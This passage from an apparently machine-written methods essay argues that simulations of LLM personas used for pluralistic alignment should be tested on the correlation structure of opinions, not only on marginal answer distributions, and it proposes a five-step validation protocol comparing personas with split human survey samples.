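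Steering a model toward one stated value also requires little structure. Steering it toward a group requires more because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, the group's members may still disagree. Structure also matters if a model guesses a user's other opinions from one it knows. Suppose half the public supports stricter gun laws, half supports a carbon tax, and the two opinions correlate at 0.3. Then 65% of those who support stricter gun laws also support the tax, so a model that assumes they all do is wrong about the other 35%.

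Of the types of pluralism, distributional pluralism depends most on structure. Sorensen and colleagues define a model as distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely as the population to give each response to a given prompt. This definition covers only the marginal distribution if the prompt is a single question, but it also covers every correlation between answers if the prompt is a whole questionnaire and the response is a full set of answers. Test designers can choose either, and the standard benchmarks use single questions.

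### Benchmarks that score each question separately

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment. OpinionQA compares a model's answers with those of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. GlobalOpinionQA makes a similar comparison for more than 60 countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko explain that both benchmarks compare the human and model distributions one question at a time.

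Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from each of these and added ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. Their score is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\frac12\lVert y_{g,q}-\hat y_{g,q}\rVert_1$$

where y is the distribution of group g's answers to question q and ŷ is the model's estimate. Each term is a total variation distance, and the score averages these over questions and groups, so 0 is perfect. Anthropic's Opus did best, with an error of 0.226 when it wrote out percentages. When it wrote a sequence of 30 answers instead, its error was 0.325. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363.

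Neither format produces individual respondents. The seventh answer in the sequence for one question is unrelated to the seventh answer for another. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess each group's answers. This baseline measures how well people know what others think. A second sample from the group would instead show how well a perfect simulation could score.

Scoring groups separately catches one serious error, the swapping of two groups' answers. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups in which 80% and 20% choose an option. A model that swaps the groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right, although 60% of the answers in each group would have to change to match the real ones. The formula above would detect the swap, but it can't detect wrong covariance between questions because each term involves only one question. Williams and colleagues therefore also require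 the right correlations between questions.

### Two towns and a package of policies

In two hypothetical towns, a congestion charge and free school meals each have the support of half the residents. In the divided town, the same people support both policies, whereas in the mixed town, support for one is unrelated to support for the other.

| | Divided town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Support the congestion charge | 50% | 50% |
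| Support free school meals | 50% | 50% |
| Support both | 50% | 25% |
| Support exactly one | 0% | 50% |
| Support neither | 50% | 25% |

A simulation of the mixed town would get a perfect score on these two questions if we compared it with the divided town. But the council would need different advice in each town if it wanted to combine the policies in one package. If residents vote for the package only when they like both parts, it gets 50% in the divided town and 25% in the mixed one. If they vote for it when they like at least one part, it gets 50% in the divided town and 75% in the mixed one. A simulated panel with the wrong structure can therefore make a package look more or less popular than it is, depending on how people weigh its parts.

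The error can grow with the number of policies in the package. If five policies each have 50% support, 50% of people support all five when the same people support every policy, but only about 3% do when support for each policy is independent of support for the others.

For any two policies, if we count support as 1 and opposition as 0,

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B)+\operatorname{cov}(A,B)$$

In the earlier example of preference tuning, sharpening raised the covariance between two statements from 0.06 among people to 0.23 among personas, while support for each statement stayed at 50%. As a result, 31% of people agree with both statements, compared with 48% of personas. A council that relied on those personas would think its town was much like the divided town.

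Asking a model directly for the joint figures can also fail, because its answers may contradict each other. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) applies a known problem from missing-data statistics, in which conditional probabilities specified separately may not belong to any single joint distribution. For example, a model might estimate that half the residents support each policy, that 80% of those who support the charge also support the meals, and that 60% of those who support the meals also support the charge. These estimates cannot all be true of the same town, because the first conditional estimate implies that 40% of residents support both policies and the second implies 30%.

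Structure may also affect a panel whose members discuss the package. The mixed town has residents who agree with each side about something and could broker a compromise, while the divided town has none. But realistic opinions don't guarantee realistic discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes matching the population's opinions from changing minds through discussion, and researchers have to test the two separately.

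### Structure as a separate level of validation

Kutzner and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a simulated sample is valid should say at which level. They distinguish four:

| Level | What has to match people |
|---|---|
| Location | Averages and proportions |
| Dispersion | The spread of answers |
| Response process | Reactions to wording, question order and repetition |
| Structure | Correlations, factors and invariance across the groups compared |

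Other levels test whether experiments have the same effects on personas as on people and, most importantly, whether the simulation predicts what people do. Exploratory work needs only the first three levels. A simulated sample that replaces people in a comparison between groups also needs structural evidence, experimental evidence, and some human data for calibration. Under these rules, personas have to pass the structural level before a researcher uses them to compare how two parties view a package of policies.

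Each level has an upper and a lower limit based on human data, so simulated responses fail if they are more neatly structured than human responses. The limits should come from people who answered under the same conditions as the model. In one classic study, the correlation between satisfaction with life in general and satisfaction with one part of it was 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A simulated correlation of 0.67 could therefore be accurate for one question order and far too high for the other.

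In a companion study of nine models, Chidichimo and colleagues found that a good result at one level doesn't carry over to the next. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest average error in the distributions of answers to Big Five items. On another personality dataset, it either agreed with both statements in an opposite pair or disagreed with both 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. In a 2026 US Census Bureau survey, people's answers to items about the same construct correlated about 0.20 more strongly than their answers to items about different constructs. For the four models with usable estimates, this difference was between −0.09 and 0.07.

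Kutzner and colleagues nevertheless doubt the value of structure. They predict that it will be at most weakly related to how well a simulation predicts behaviour, and that response process will matter more. If they are right, that would be a strong reason not to rely on structural tests when a simulation is meant to forecast who will switch to a new electricity tariff. It matters less for pluralistic alignment, where the target is often opinion itself, which they accept as a valid target. Some of them work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences and paid for the others' working time.

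### Personas as judges and sources of preference data

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, and giving the judge a demographic persona is an obvious way to make the judging more diverse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models that rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. They checked whether naming a demographic group in the prompt brought each model's distribution of ratings closer to that of real annotators from that group.

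For base models, naming the group in the prompt helped on average for every racial and gender group. For instruction-tuned models, it helped for White annotators and men but hurt for Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 above the average for all annotators, but naming them raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated texts only 0.003 above the average, but naming them raised the ratings by 0.039. Without any persona, the tuned models still matched people better than the base models did.

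Occhipinti and colleagues scored the distribution for each text separately, so their results don't show whether people who find one joke offensive tend to find another offensive. Other proposals also evaluate personas one judgment at a time. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests whether persona ratings could help train a model of annotator disagreement, and measures their correlation with human ratings and their average error. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines the predictions of several personas per group into one opinion distribution for the population.

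Getting the structure of the personas' opinions wrong does little direct damage if developers pool all the comparisons to train a single reward model, because standard training ignores which judgments came from the same person. Structure matters when developers try to learn several sets of preferences from the data. If the personas' opinions follow a party line too closely, a method that clusters people will find the parties and miss everyone who agrees with each party on some issues. The resulting system might still seem pluralistic because it offers two points of view.

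Structure can also change which policy or model a jury seems to favour. Sorensen and colleagues describe jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which estimate how much each member of a jury values an outcome and combine these values with a welfare function. One family of such functions is

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where j is the value to juror i, and a higher α (other than 1, which needs a separate formula) gives more weight to those who get little. Suppose the council adopts both policies, and each resident gains 1 for every policy they support. With α = 0, welfare is the plain average, which is 1 in both towns. With α = 0.5, it is 0.50 in the divided town and 0.73 in the mixed one, because fewer people in the mixed town get nothing. Marginals are enough for the plain average here, but any concern for how unequally people benefit requires the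 joint distribution.

### Is simulation the right standard for pluralism?

An assistant can serve people with differing values without simulating any of them, by explaining the main positions on an issue and leaving the choice to the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An assistant can also adapt to its user. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate aim, because predicting one person's preferences well doesn't show that a model represents disagreement in a population.

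This is a good reason not to require measurement invariance of every chatbot, but it doesn't apply when a model's answers replace the public's, as in a simulated panel, a jury of personas or synthetic preference data. Developers who use a model this way are claiming to represent a population, and someone should test that claim.

A second objection is that simulating groups can entrench stereotypes about them. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models describe themselves as people of different genders and ethnicities. They argue that survey answers should differ between groups where real opinions do, but that self-descriptions shouldn't differ solely because of race or gender. Self-descriptions were less varied for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas' texts were in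 another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

Structural tests partly address the objection that persona prompting produces stereotypes, because they penalise a model for exaggerating group differences or making a group's members too alike. Wu and Bodhwani add that tests should include questions on which groups agree, since a model that invents differences there amplifies stereotypes. Lutz and colleagues found that using an interview format, and names instead of explicit labels such as "Hispanic woman", can reduce stereotyping. But a perfectly accurate simulation would still reproduce real prejudice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that distributional pluralism gives common opinions more weight even if they are harmful. Accuracy tests cannot remove that problem, so developers have to decide where simulated opinion is appropriate.

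Demographic groups may also be the wrong units for evaluation. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites evidence that demographic details alone are not enough to predict how individuals judge texts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) instead shows a model examples of one person's past judgments and has it predict that person's next one. For representing an individual, this is a more promising approach than a list of attributes.

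When demographics predict attitudes weakly, tests within groups matter more, because most of the covariance then comes from differences between members of the same group. Demographic groups can still show whom a model misrepresents, even if they explain little about any one person. Researchers can run the same tests on groups defined by values or past judgments, but they should form the groups with one set of questions and test structure with another. Otherwise, a method that chooses clusters to explain the correlations will leave little covariance within the clusters to test.

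### A test protocol

Researchers should decide which population and groups the simulation is meant to represent before generating answers. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, and more than a third didn't define a target population.

Researchers should then randomly divide the human respondents into a reference half and a comparison half. The personas copy the attributes of people in the comparison half and answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation, in the survey's question order. At every step, researchers compare the personas and the comparison half with the reference half. The comparison half's result is the human baseline.

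| Step | Comparison with the reference half | Expected human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginals | Distribution of answers to each question in each group | A small distance, due to sampling |
| 2. Spread within groups | Ratio of variances for each question | Close to 1 |
| 3. Covariance within groups | Size and pattern of the covariances in each group | A small distance, due to sampling |
| 4. Measurement invariance | Loadings, then intercepts or thresholds, for members of the same group | Equal apart from sampling error |
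| 5. Differential item functioning | Difference in the group gap on each item at equal trait levels | Few flagged items, with small differences |

The order of the tests helps researchers interpret failures. The spread test comes before the covariance and invariance tests because constant answers and unused options can make those tests impossible. In the benchmark by Chidichimo and colleagues, all nine models left out options that people used in the European Social Survey, so the researchers could not run the planned invariance test. Wrong averages don't prevent the later tests, so researchers should still run every test that the data allow.

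For the third step, some people and personas should answer twice, so researchers can distinguish excess structure from a lack of random error. Personas can easily be too consistent. When a personality questionnaire contained the same item twice, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time on average, and seven of the nine models did so more often.

Two controls without a language model show whether the tests work. Answers drawn independently from each group's human distributions should pass the first two steps and fail the third if people's answers covary within groups. If they pass the third step anyway, the test isn't sensitive enough. A Gaussian copula fitted to the reference half should come close to the human baseline on all three steps. *Plausible but Not Valid* treats the copula as the most important comparison, because a language model that doesn't outperform it adds nothing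 to the human covariances.

Researchers should report results for each group, show the worst group's result next to the average, and say when a group is too small to judge. Kutzner and colleagues warn that 30 human respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction. In one of the experiments that Chidichimo and colleagues used, only one of 400 item-group combinations had enough people.

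Finally, researchers should run all five steps on the base model and each tuned version, using the same personas and both prompt formats suggested earlier. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on marginals. For Llama 2 13B, for example, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers was 0.37 before tuning and 0.53 after it (0 is a perfect match). A tuned model could do better than its base model on marginals and worse on covariance, or the reverse. If the covariance is wrong only after tuning, developers should look at the tuning data and method. If it is already wrong in the base model, changing the tuning alone may not fix it.
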